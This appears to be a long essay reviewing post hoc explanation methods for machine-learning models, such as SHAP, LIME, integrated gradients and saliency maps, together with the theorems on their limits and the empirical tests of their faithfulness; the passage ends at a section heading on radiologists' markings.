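Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients. The model ignored seven of the ten features, but conditional Shapley values still gave those seven credit. The method averages each feature's credit over every order in which the features can be added. If none of a patient's exact values appears elsewhere in the data, the first feature in any order is enough to identify the patient, so it gets all the credit. Averaging over the orders then gives every feature the same score, whatever the model does.

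Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the unconditional version of SHAP is right, because explaining a model means asking what would happen if somebody changed its inputs, and the ordinary correlations between those inputs don't matter to that question. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version but often approximated it with the unconditional one, so in Janzing and colleagues' view the approximation was better than the definition.

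The unconditional version also has a drawback, which is that it mixes features from different people and can produce a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history. If x1 and x2 are always equal in the data, it still evaluates the model on (1, 0), an input absent from the training data that the model may handle strangely. For an audit of whether a model uses race, the unconditional version seems clearly better. However, its score of 0 for race doesn't show that the model treats the groups alike, since this model flags one group four times as often as the other.

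### What a list of scores leaves out

A better baseline doesn't fix other omissions, most obviously interactions between features. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives the example x1 + 2 × x2 × x3, where the features are independent and average zero. At (1, 1, 1), all three get a score of 1, because x2 and x3 share the 2 they produce together. But changing x2 or x3 alone has twice the effect of changing x1. Such combinations are common in language. In *SPEX* (2025), Kang, Butler and colleagues found that a method that scores one word at a time assigns positive sentiment to both "never" and "fails" in "Her acting never fails to impress", so the reader can't tell that the praise depends on having both words.

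A single score for a feature can hide how it acts with other features, and this is common in tabular data. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, compared the effect of each feature by itself with its effect alongside the person's other features. The other features may make it redundant by already producing the same effect, switch it off, amplify it, or reverse its direction. On eight real datasets, 45 to 57% of the pairs of features with almost equal SHAP values acted in different ways. In a model of medical insurance costs, a single score for smoking hides that smoking had a large effect by itself and that the other features increased or reduced this effect depending on whether the person's body-mass index was above or below 30.

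The scores also leave out thresholds. An applicant with all four of the lender's items has 10 points. With a baseline of no items, the job scores 4, the home 3, and the other two items 2 and 1, so the job and the home look similar in importance. But without the home the applicant still has 7 points and gets the loan, while without the job the applicant has 6 and the lender refuses. Nobody could work this out from the scores alone, because they don't include the pass mark.

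A local explanation may also stop being true a short distance from the input it explains. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that features that matter near one input may not matter elsewhere. They also warn that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. Their method can estimate how well the linear explanation matches the model's outputs on the altered copies, and they suggest showing users that estimate.

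Attributions omit intermediate steps by design. Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks with the same outputs on every input get the same attributions, a property they call implementation invariance. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) states that an attribution must ignore every aspect of the implementation. For inputs between 0 and 1, the OR network and its equivalent, 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), must therefore get the same scores, although their steps differ.

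This rule makes sense because training can reach different weights that compute the same function, and Sundararajan and colleagues don't want an explanation to depend on which ones it happened to find. Methods that pass credit back through the layers can break the rule, but their scores still don't describe the network's steps. Sundararajan and Najmi demonstrate the problem with Deep SHAP, a version of SHAP that works layer by layer, using the product of three inputs that all equal 1. The scores are ¼, ¼ and ½ if the network multiplies x1 and x2 first, but ½, ¼ and ¼ if it multiplies x2 and x3 first. A reader who doesn't know the order would probably conclude that one input matters more than the others.

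A saliency map highlights part of an image but doesn't show how the network uses that part. Simonyan and colleagues used their maps to locate objects in a competition, although their network had only been trained on labels for whole images. They had an error rate of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, so the maps carry information about where the evidence is. Rudin objects that a bright patch on an animal's face would look much the same whether the network recognised a cat or mistook it for something else. She also criticises the practice of showing maps only for correct answers, which makes this problem harder to notice.

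Showing which part of an image a network used is sometimes enough to reveal a fault. Rudin describes a medical network that relied on the word "portable" printed on X-ray images, and she accepts that even a post hoc explanation would have exposed the problem, since a word in the corner of a scan is plainly the wrong thing to use. Highlighting the lung is much less informative, because a sound network and a faulty one would both use it. Some properties also can't be traced to one part of an image. Ribeiro and colleagues note that LIME can't explain a model that labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone, since every patch has the same tone.

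### Adding the interactions back

Interactions are the omission that researchers have tried hardest to repair. An interaction index gives scores to combinations of features as well as to single ones. For a pair, the basic quantity is the effect of both together minus their separate effects:

F(1, 1) − F(1, 0) − F(0, 1) + F(0, 0)

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, built an index from such differences that still adds up to the change in the output. For the three models with identical Shapley values, it gives:

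| Model | x1 alone | x2 alone | x1 and x2 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Average of the inputs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

This fully distinguishes the models. The three scores and the baseline output are enough to rebuild the whole four-row table, but they are four numbers, so the explanation is now as long as the table.

As the number of features grows, a complete set of scores quickly becomes useless to a human reader. Thirty features have 435 pairs, 4,060 triples and over a billion combinations in all. A text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) arranges SHAP's interaction values in a grid of every feature against every other, and even that grid would have a million cells for such a text.

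One way to shorten the list of interactions is to stop at pairs. Dhamdhere and colleagues' index then adds larger interactions to the scores of the largest combinations it allows, so a pair's score may include effects that need three or four features. They accept this as a trade-off, since allowing larger combinations makes the scores purer but the explanation longer. Ordinary Shapley values are the extreme case, since they score only single features. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023) restates an old result that Shapley values divide each interaction equally among its members.

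The alternative is to look only for the interactions that matter. Kang and colleagues designed SPEX on the assumption that a few small combinations of words produce most of a language model's output. It masks words in chosen patterns and identifies the combinations responsible using an error-correcting code, like those that recover messages from a noisy channel. SPEX handles about 1,000 inputs, while earlier interaction indices could handle about 20. On long inputs, it reconstructed the model's outputs up to 20% better than methods that score one word at a time.

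A follow-up, *ProxySPEX* (2025), needs fewer runs of the model because it also assumes that large interactions usually come with smaller ones among the same words. That assumption could fail if the model behaves like XOR. When each XOR input is equally likely to be on or off, knowing just one doesn't help predict the output, so there is no smaller effect to lead the method to the interaction. Language models may rarely behave this way, but a user who relies on the assumption wouldn't find out when they do.

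Even an accurate interaction score can be ambiguous. Suppose SHAP fills in missing inputs with 0 or 1 equally often. For OR at (1, 1), the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25, because each input makes the other redundant. For AND at (1, 0), it is 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 = −0.25, because the input that is 0 cancels the effect of the other. In tests on functions with known answers, Oh found that interaction values alone never distinguished these two situations. Labels that also accounted for what the remaining features do by themselves were right about three quarters of the time.

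Interactions between features can make a model slow to explain even when its form is readable. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) studied additive networks, which add up separate functions of small groups of features, on bicycle hire data. Allowing groups of four features instead of two raised accuracy from 0.916 to 0.930. But a program that produces explanations guaranteed to be correct took an average of four minutes per case with groups of two and fifteen minutes with groups of three. With groups of four, it found a usable explanation within an hour in only 32% of cases.

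Enouen and Liu (2025) prove in *InstaSHAP* that SHAP reliably describes a model's behaviour only when there are no interactions, including those that arise from correlated features. They therefore recommend a test, which is to train an additive model, with one curve per feature, on the same data. SHAP's scores are generally trustworthy if the additive model is as accurate as the black box. If it is much less accurate, as it was for bird photographs, the scores probably leave out something important. But when the additive model is as accurate, a developer could use it instead of the black box and wouldn't need SHAP.

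## Is some error unavoidable in principle?

Better post hoc methods could repair some of these omissions. Rudin argues that no method could repair all of them: "Explanations must be wrong." If an explanation agreed with the model on every input, people could use the explanation and throw the model away. Since they could follow the explanation, the model would have been interpretable in the first place. A model that is too complicated to follow therefore can't have a perfect explanation.

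The first step is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The ten-layer folding network has a graph with 1,024 straight pieces, yet a one-line rule describes its output exactly. If someone trained a large, tangled network until it computed the same function, the rule would be right for every input from 0 to 1. The rule could replace the network, as Rudin says, but that doesn't make the rule wrong, and the network's weights would still be unreadable. The rule would have perfect fidelity to the network's output without describing the network's steps, and Rudin's argument doesn't distinguish between the two.

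She also considers an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time. Because it is wrong in the other 10% of cases, in her view people can trust neither the explanation nor the black box. These errors are a good reason not to rely on the explanation, at least if nobody can tell which cases it gets wrong. But the black box may be right in all of those cases, so the unreliable explanation removes one reason to trust the model without being evidence that the model is bad.

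To reach Rudin's conclusion, we need a further premise: that nothing equivalent to the model is simple enough to follow.

### Models with no shorter equivalent

One way to make this premise exact is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given output. A million repetitions of "01" have very low complexity because a one-line program can print them. A long series of coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the series itself.

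In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) applies this measure to models. If an explanation is shorter than every program that computes the model, it must differ from the model on at least one input. Otherwise, the explanation would itself be a program that computes the model, and so could not be shorter than all of them. Conversely, any model that a short program can compute, such as the folding network, has a perfect short explanation.

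One wrong answer in a billion satisfies this theorem, so it allows almost perfect explanations. Rao's proof gives a larger error for models that are random tables of yes/no answers, where any explanation shorter than about 18% of the table is wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. He claims the same for explanations nearly as long as the table, which is too strong, because a program that stores 60% of the table and answers "yes" to everything else is wrong only about 20% of the time. With 30 yes/no inputs, 18% of the table is about 190 million bits. A network with a million weights takes up far less than that, so the result doesn't apply to it.

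### How many bits a complete explanation needs

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, draw a more useful premise from the task instead of the model. They ask how much information the right answer adds to the prompt and how well the model predicts that answer.

Let x be the prompt and y the answer. C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that prints y when it has x as input. Q(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to y, and −log₂ Q(y | x) is its log-perplexity. A probability of 1/8 gives a log-perplexity of 3 bits, and a good model has low values because it gives high probabilities to right answers. Finally, e is a complete explanation of the model's behaviour on x, with |e| characters of at most L bits each. Suzuki and Wang prove that

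−log₂ Q(y | x) + L|e| + 2 log₂(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on the model, the prompt or the answer. In words, the log-perplexity plus the length of the explanation must be at least the complexity of the answer, apart from a constant and a small logarithmic term.

Suzuki and Wang call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible answer as precisely as anyone likes. This definition requires only perfect fidelity, not faithfulness in the stricter sense.

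The proof turns the explanation into part of a description of the answer. If a prompt has three possible answers, to which the model gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, we can divide a line from 0 to 1 into stretches of those lengths, one for each answer. A few binary digits can identify a stretch, and shorter stretches need more. Here the codes could be 0, 10 and 11. In general, the number of digits is within about four of the log-perplexity. Someone with the prompt, the explanation and the code can calculate the probabilities, redraw the line and find the answer. Since the explanation and the code together describe the answer, they can't be shorter than its shortest description. The logarithmic term accounts for the extra digits needed to mark where the explanation ends and the code begins.

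Suppose an answer takes 10,000 bits to encode given only the prompt, but 2,000 bits using the model's probabilities. A complete explanation then needs about 8,000 bits of information that the model stores and the prompt lacks. That is equivalent to about 240 arbitrary ten-digit phone numbers. If a model can recite that many on request, a complete explanation of its reply has to contain them all. The explanation could be much shorter if the model recited 2,400 digits of pi, because a short program can calculate those.

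Suzuki and Wang conclude that four things can't all be true: the task is complex, the model performs well, the explanation is short enough to understand, and the explanation is completely faithful. Their theorem also covers explanations that are long but easy to understand because they are repetitive, since a short program could replace them.

### How much the theorem rules out

At 7 bits per character, 8,000 bits is about 1,143 characters, or roughly 200 words, which takes about a minute to read. The theorem also doesn't imply that the explanation of a single answer must be much longer than the answer, because writing out the answer is always one way to describe it. If a chatbot's reply is short enough to read, the theorem doesn't rule out a complete explanation that is too.

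For a single yes/no decision, the theorem rules out almost nothing. The decision takes one bit to write down, and "refused with probability 0.98" is a complete explanation by this definition. It gives the probability of both outcomes for that applicant, but no reason for the refusal.

The bound matters more for long outputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels takes about 1.2 million bits at eight bits per number, so a complete explanation could need up to about 30,000 words. A million loan decisions together form an output of a million bits. If the model always makes the same decision about the same application and no short rule gives all its decisions, explaining them all could take close to a million bits. A few lines are enough if the lender decides by adding up points.

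Suzuki and Wang point out that a researcher can also attach a record of the network's internal activity to its output. The explanation must then account for that activity too, which makes the theorem relevant to faithfulness in the stricter sense. Such records can be very long, but their complexity may be much lower than their length.

Randomness in the data doesn't force explanations to be long. A record of 10,000 coin tosses has a complexity of about 10,000 bits, but the best possible model gives each toss a probability of 1/2, so the record's log-perplexity is also 10,000 bits. Because the two are about equal, the explanation needs no further detail, and "each toss is heads half the time" is complete. The same is true of the noise in rearrest or credit data. In Suzuki and Wang's own example of a demanding task, the answer is always the same long, irregular string. The task involves no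 chance, yet its complexity can be arbitrarily high. The phone numbers are a task of this kind.

Nobody can check directly whether a real task is complex enough. No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every string, and a string that looks irregular may be the output of a short program that no one has found. Suzuki and Wang admit that the complexity of language is a hypothesis. Their evidence is that computers wrote poor text until models became very large. This is suggestive, but it could also mean that researchers missed a shorter program that writes well.

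The constant c is another difficulty, because it depends on the program that interprets the explanation. If that program already contains the phone numbers, the explanation can refer to them. Human readers also bring a lot of knowledge, so a short explanation may be complete for an expert and useless to someone else. For explanations of a few thousand bits, the constant could easily be larger than everything else in the formula.

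Even where the theorem applies, it rules out only perfect explanations. Suzuki and Wang leave open how large the error of a short explanation must be, and it could be negligible. They recommend explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use, and they want regulation to assume explanations will always be incomplete. The theorem supports that recommendation for large language and image models, if the hypothesis about complexity is right. It gives much less support for accepting a poor explanation of a single loan decision.

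### Scores that fit opposite behaviours

Another kind of theorem covers specific methods and is more informative about single decisions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

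A small example shows why these properties cause problems. A network has one input z and two hidden units, h1 = ReLU(z) and h2 = ReLU(z − 1). The input is z = 2 and the baseline is z = 0. Because z is the only feature, completeness requires its score to equal the output at z = 2 minus the output at z = 0.

| Network | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Score for z | Effect of raising z slightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
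| 0.5 × h1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | output rises |
| h1 − h2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | no change |
| 2 × h1 − 3 × h2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | output falls |

If z is an applicant's income and the output is the chance of getting a loan, the applicant could read the score of 1 as advice to earn more. Earning more would raise that chance under the first network, leave it unchanged under the second and lower it under the third. Networks that behave identically near the input can also get different scores. A network that always outputs 1 is as flat at z = 2 as the second network, but its score for z is 0.

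Bilodeau and colleagues prove this for any input and any pair of behaviours, such as rising and falling. Someone who sees only the scores has to decide which of the two behaviours the model has. However they do it,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the chance of a correct verdict when the model has the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the chance of a correct verdict when it has the second. Each is calculated for the model that makes a correct verdict least likely. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and no way of interpreting the scores is guaranteed to do better.

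The theorem assumes, first, that the feature varies continuously around the input and that the baseline includes some values outside the small range the question is about. Second, it assumes that the class of possible models is flexible enough to have either behaviour near the input while varying freely elsewhere. Neural networks of ordinary size usually satisfy both assumptions. Linear models don't satisfy the second, and attribution methods generally describe them correctly.

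The guarantee is about the worst case, so the scores could still be informative for most models. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues consider models of the form a × xⁿ − x at the input 1, where the coefficient a is drawn at random from a bell curve. They conclude that the score and the slope have opposite signs for 25 to 50% of these models. With n = 2 and a baseline equally likely to be −0.8 or 0.8, I get 31%.

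With a baseline fixed at 0.8 instead, it is only 2%. The range of 25 to 50% therefore requires the baseline values to average zero, a condition missing from the published statement. In experiments with networks trained on five tables of data and three sets of images, SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case, while slopes and LIME did much better on some of the tables.

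Their remedy is to choose a specific question and test it directly. To find out whether a model reacts to a watermark on an X-ray, for example, a researcher can change the watermark many times and watch the output. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and the researcher wants to detect a 1% change in the output when a pixel changes by up to 5%. By their formula, five random trials detect the effect of one pixel more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. Testing ten pixels together takes about 20,000 trials, because the number of trials grows exponentially with the number of features. The method is reliable, but it tests only one question at a time and requires running the model, which a rejected loan applicant usually can't do.

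Another remedy is to supply a guarantee about the model along with the explanation. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model might behave on other inputs more than the prediction alone does. They prove that slopes are uninformative if the model could be any smooth function, and that SHAP values are uninformative if it could be any decision tree. Both become informative when the model is simple enough, for instance when the tree has few levels.

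Suppose an applicant's score is 0.6, the pass mark is 0.7, and the slope is 0.1 for every extra £1,000 of income. If the curve can bend in any way, we can't infer anything from this about an applicant with £2,000 more. If the slope can change by at most 0.01 per £1,000, the new score must be between 0.78 and 0.82, so they pass. The explanation is the same in both cases, but it is useful only when we know the limit on how much the slope can change. Günther and colleagues suspect that useful local explanations for every input exist only if the model is already simple, which is close to Rudin's view.

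Simplicity isn't always enough when features are correlated. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features can fail on very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, and recommends scoring groups instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete. ("Complete" has a different meaning here, roughly that the ranking orders every pair of features.) For example, if a table lists height in both centimetres and inches, one model may use the centimetres and an equally accurate one the inches. A faithful ranking would have to differ between the two models, so it wouldn't be stable. This is a problem for someone who wants to know which features matter in general, but it doesn't prevent a correct explanation of a particular model.

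### Explanations that are accurate in one place

Local methods avoid some of these problems by aiming for accuracy only near one input. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight popular methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients, all fit a linear model to the black box. The methods differ in the neighbourhood they use and how they measure error.

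Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any model in the simple class can achieve across all inputs. However accurate an explanation is in one neighbourhood, its error reaches at least d in another. For example, the output of the network h1 − h2 rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. Between z = 0 and z = 2, the best straight line has a worst-case error of 0.25, so d = 0.25. The explanation "always 1" is perfect near z = 2 but wrong by 1 at z = 0.

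The theorem is less discouraging than its name suggests, because it follows almost directly from the definition of d, and the bad neighbourhood may be far away or contain inputs that never occur. In practice, it means that nobody can call an explanation the best without saying which neighbourhood it is for.

If the black box belongs to the simple class, d is zero and a local explanation can recover the whole model. This is another exception to Rudin's claim. Suppose the lender who gives 4, 3, 2 and 1 points keeps the formula secret but reports each applicant's total. An outsider could recover the formula exactly by submitting five applications, one with no items and one with each item alone. Such a model is a black box only because it is secret, so a perfect explanation is both possible and useful.

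Finding a good explanation may still take more runs of the model than a user can carry out. In *The Query Channel*, Karakaya and Ercetin (2026) treat LIME and Kernel SHAP as receivers of a noisy message that lists the features that matter. If five of an image's 50 patches matter, there are about 2.1 million possible lists, so identifying the right one takes 21 bits. With 200 smaller patches, it takes 31 bits. If each run supplies a tenth of a bit, the method needs at least 210 runs in the first case and 312 in the second. Karakaya and Ercetin prove that, for any method, when the required information per run exceeds what a run can supply, the chance of error approaches 100% as the problem grows.

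They treat the model's departures from a straight line as random noise, which is a simplification. A user can often solve the problem by running the model more times, but very fine patches may require more runs than is practical. This limit is separate from the complexity limit because it applies even when a short, correct explanation exists.

Few of these theorems quantify how wrong an imperfect explanation can be for the person reading it. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) does so by relating the average error across a neighbourhood to the error in the part the explanation describes. Suppose an explanation names five yes/no features, and every combination of values is equally likely. Only one combination in 32 matches the person on all five, so an average error of 1% could come entirely from those matching cases, where the error would be 32%. In tests, the error in the cases an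 explanation described was usually much smaller than the worst case, and a low average error was a fairly reliable sign that the explanation was accurate for those cases.

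## How inaccurate are post hoc explanations when tested?

Worst-case theorems don't establish how often explanations of real networks are wrong. Testing this is difficult because nobody has a record of the true reasons for a network's output to compare an explanation with. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that if researchers knew which pixels were important to the output, they wouldn't need to estimate it. Every test therefore needs a substitute for the true reasons, and a poor substitute can make a good method fail or a bad one pass.

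Most of the tests use images, and several of the methods tested are variations on the slope. SmoothGrad averages the slopes over many noisy copies of an image. Guided Backprop traces the slope back through the network but drops negative values at each ReLU. Grad-CAM uses a late layer of the network, where the image has shrunk to a coarse grid, so its heat maps are smooth blobs.

### Scrambling the network

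An explanation of a network should at least depend on the network's weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by replacing trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back layer by layer. The tests used a large network for photographs and smaller ones for handwritten digits and clothing. The slopes and Grad-CAM changed, but Guided Backprop didn't, even when every weight was random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects without using a trained model.

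The signed scores from integrated gradients lost all correlation with the originals almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the map. The method multiplies by the pixel values to calculate the scores, so the image stays visible regardless of what the network has learned.

A random-number generator would also pass this randomization test, since its maps change every time. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove that pure noise gets close to the best possible score. Gradients in ReLU networks are noisy, which may partly explain why gradient maps did well. Scrambling the top layers also leaves the lower ones intact, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. For example, if the lower layers ignore the surface of a lake, the lake stays irrelevant whatever happens above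 them.

Binder and colleagues also tested explanations by covering parts of each image with a blurred copy and watching the output. Guided Backprop did much better than slopes and integrated gradients, which reverses the earlier ranking. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) kept the scrambling test but used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backprop and plain slopes both passed. But neither paper disputes that an explanation should depend on the model. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the original test and found that every method that leaves the slopes unmodified, including a version of SHAP, was sensitive to the weights.

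Researchers still use the scrambling test on newer networks. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) included vision transformers of several sizes, and larger models did not reliably give better maps. Its scrambling tests used only 32 images and a single run, so they are weak evidence about any particular method. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) describes a vision transformer with built-in explanations. Scrambling its last stage reduced the rank correlation between old and new explanations from 1 to 0. The terms of each explanation also added up to the network's score almost exactly on all 5,794 test images of birds. Adding up correctly would prove little about a post hoc method because, as Sarpong and Commey point out, the terms add up by definition in some methods. These include SHAP and integrated gradients.

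### Removing what the explanation ranks highest

If the pixels that an explanation marks as important really are important, deleting them should make the network fail. But the network may also fail because a photograph with most of its pixels missing is unlike anything in its training data.

Hooker and colleagues tested a network that correctly classified 76.7% of ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But new networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.5%, so most of the original drop came from unfamiliar images rather than lost information.

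The ROAR (remove and retrain) test replaces the highest-ranked pixels in the training and test images, then trains five networks from scratch. The table shows the accuracy of those networks with 90% of the pixels replaced. Lower accuracy means a better ranking.

| How the pixels were ranked | Bird species (%) | Types of food (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No pixels replaced | 66.7 | 84.5 |
| At random | 38.1 | 68.4 |
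| Edge detector | 44.3 | 69.6 |
| Slopes | 56.1 | 78.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 60.3 | 80.9 |
| Guided Backprop | 59.8 | 75.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.0 | 83.1 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.4 | 8.3 |
| VarGrad | 9.2 | 15.7 |

Four well-known methods did worse than choosing pixels at random. The new networks kept almost all their accuracy when they were given only the 10% of pixels that SmoothGrad had ranked lowest. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. The first squares the slopes before averaging them, and the second measures how much the slopes vary between the noisy copies.

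The poor result is partly due to negative scores. A pixel with a large negative score may matter a great deal, but the ranking puts it at the bottom, so it stays in the image. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores from slopes, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop, all three methods became slightly better than random. That is still a poor result for methods that have access to the whole network.

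Retraining also means that ROAR tests a different network from the one the explanation describes. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, give the example of a model that uses x1 when x2 would work just as well. A model retrained without x1 learns to use x2 and is equally accurate, so an explanation that correctly identifies x1 as important fails the test. Hooker and colleagues recognise this problem and measure accuracy at several levels of removal, because accuracy should drop sharply once the last copy of the information is gone.

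The opposite error is also possible. Suppose the right answer is always the value of x1. An explanation that ranks x1 first will then get the best possible ROAR score, even if the model it describes ignores x1. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) uses a similar example to prove that a ROAR score can improve while the explanation loses all its information about the model.

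They then showed that something like this happens with real images. Blurring a heat map can't add information about the network, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. The reason seems to be the shape of the deleted area, because scattered pixels are easier to fill in from their neighbours than a whole missing part, such as a bird's head. On bird photographs, erasing half the pixels at random left the retrained networks 71% accurate, while erasing one random rectangle of the same size left them 28% accurate.

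This casts some doubt on the two winners, because Hooker and colleagues noticed that both appeared to remove whole objects. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar pattern on small images. Grad-CAM did well, and another method matched it after the researchers smoothed that method's maps. With integrated gradients, Guided Backprop and a version of SHAP, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels were gone. Blurred maps also scored better in 78 of 81 comparisons using ROAD, a revised version of ROAR.

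If we go back to testing without retraining, the ranking of methods depends heavily on what replaces the deleted pixels, according to *Back to the Baseline* (2025). *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes training the model itself on text with gaps, so that test inputs with missing words resemble its training data. This seems a sensible answer to the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but only people who can train the model can use it.

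### Planting a reason

Researchers can also create cases where they know the true reason for a network's output. Zhou and colleagues collected photographs of easily confused bird species and relabeled them at random. They then altered every image in one class, for example with a watermark, a blur or a change of brightness. The birds no longer predicted the label, so a network that ignored the alteration would be right only about half the time. Of 100 networks, 70 were right more than 95% of the time, so they must have used the alteration.

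Almost all the credit should therefore have gone to the altered area. SHAP did better than LIME, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and gradients, but gave that area only 69% of the credit on average. Spreading the credit evenly over the image would have given it 40%. The methods were also better at showing the presence of a watermark than its absence, although a network can base its decision on either.

The result for text was worse. Zhou and colleagues gave random labels to 12,000 beer reviews, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The network predicted the labels correctly more than 97% of the time, which was possible only by using these words. A network's attention weights set how much each word contributes to its summary of a text, and some researchers treat them as an explanation. The articles received 8.6% of the attention,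 only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

A real auditor has a harder task, because they don't know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs. They called a network faulty if adding the cue made it assign more than 85% of other images to that class, and sound if it did so for fewer than 10%. The table shows their results for the tag on hand X-rays, scored by how similar two maps look. Scores above 0.75 mean high similarity, and scores from 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity.

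| Comparison | Slopes | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network's map of a tagged image, and the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound network's map of a tagged image, and the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and sound networks' maps of an untagged image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the methods find a visible tag in a faulty network, but the second shows that they highlight it almost as much when the network ignores it. On dog photographs, the slopes matched the tag slightly better for sound networks (0.76) than for faulty ones (0.71). An auditor who saw the tag highlighted would therefore have little reason to conclude that the network relied on it. All the methods struggled with the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

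Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the third row that the methods don't reliably reveal an unknown cue. The figures are a little more favourable than that, since three of the methods gave clearly different maps for the faulty and sound networks. But an auditor rarely has a sound copy of the network for comparison, and a difference between two maps doesn't identify the tag as the cause. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure whether explanations can expose unknown cues, and argues that some explanations may be effective.

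Researchers can also be wrong to assume that a network relies on a planted cue. Zhou and colleagues examined an earlier dataset in which the background always matched the animal, and found that a network could do well from the animal alone. A method that highlighted the animal might have been right, but the test would have counted it as wrong. Random labels avoid this problem, and so does checking what happens when the cue is added. Another objection is that a watermark is much simpler than most of what networks learn. *AttributionLab* (2023), which uses entirely artificial data, concedes that its tests may look primitive but defends them as a laboratory check before deployment. That seems fair, since a method that can't find the only possible reason in a simple case is unlikely to do better in a hard one.

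*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested whether attribution scores predict the effects of altering features inside a language model. The researchers altered each of 116 features found by a sparse autoencoder. For SHAP and integrated gradients, the correlation between the score and the size of the effect was 0.26 to 0.28, where 1 would be perfect. The scores were no use for predicting the direction of the effect, as the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues would lead us to expect. The weights of a simple linear classifier predicted direction better, with a correlation of 0.41.

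### Comparing explanations with each other

An easier check is to run several methods on the same decision and compare the results. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. Most compared the top features, their order and their signs rather than the exact scores, which are on different scales.

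Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four slope-based methods. For a network trained on data about defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the seven features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. For a network that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs put the same word in the same position among their top 11 words less than 10% of the time. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely about which patches mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad showed almost no agreement about single pixels, with a correlation of 0.001.

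Two methods can disagree and both be correct, as slopes and Shapley values are for the OR network. But when they disagree, a user can't read both as "the importance of each feature". Agreement is weak evidence that methods are correct, because related formulas tend to agree whether or not they are right. In the defendant data, for example, slopes agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which is an average of slopes.

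*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training networks so that post hoc explanation methods agree with one another. This might make the networks easier to explain, but once a developer has trained for agreement, that agreement is no longer an independent check on the explanations.

### Comparing heat maps with radiologists' markings

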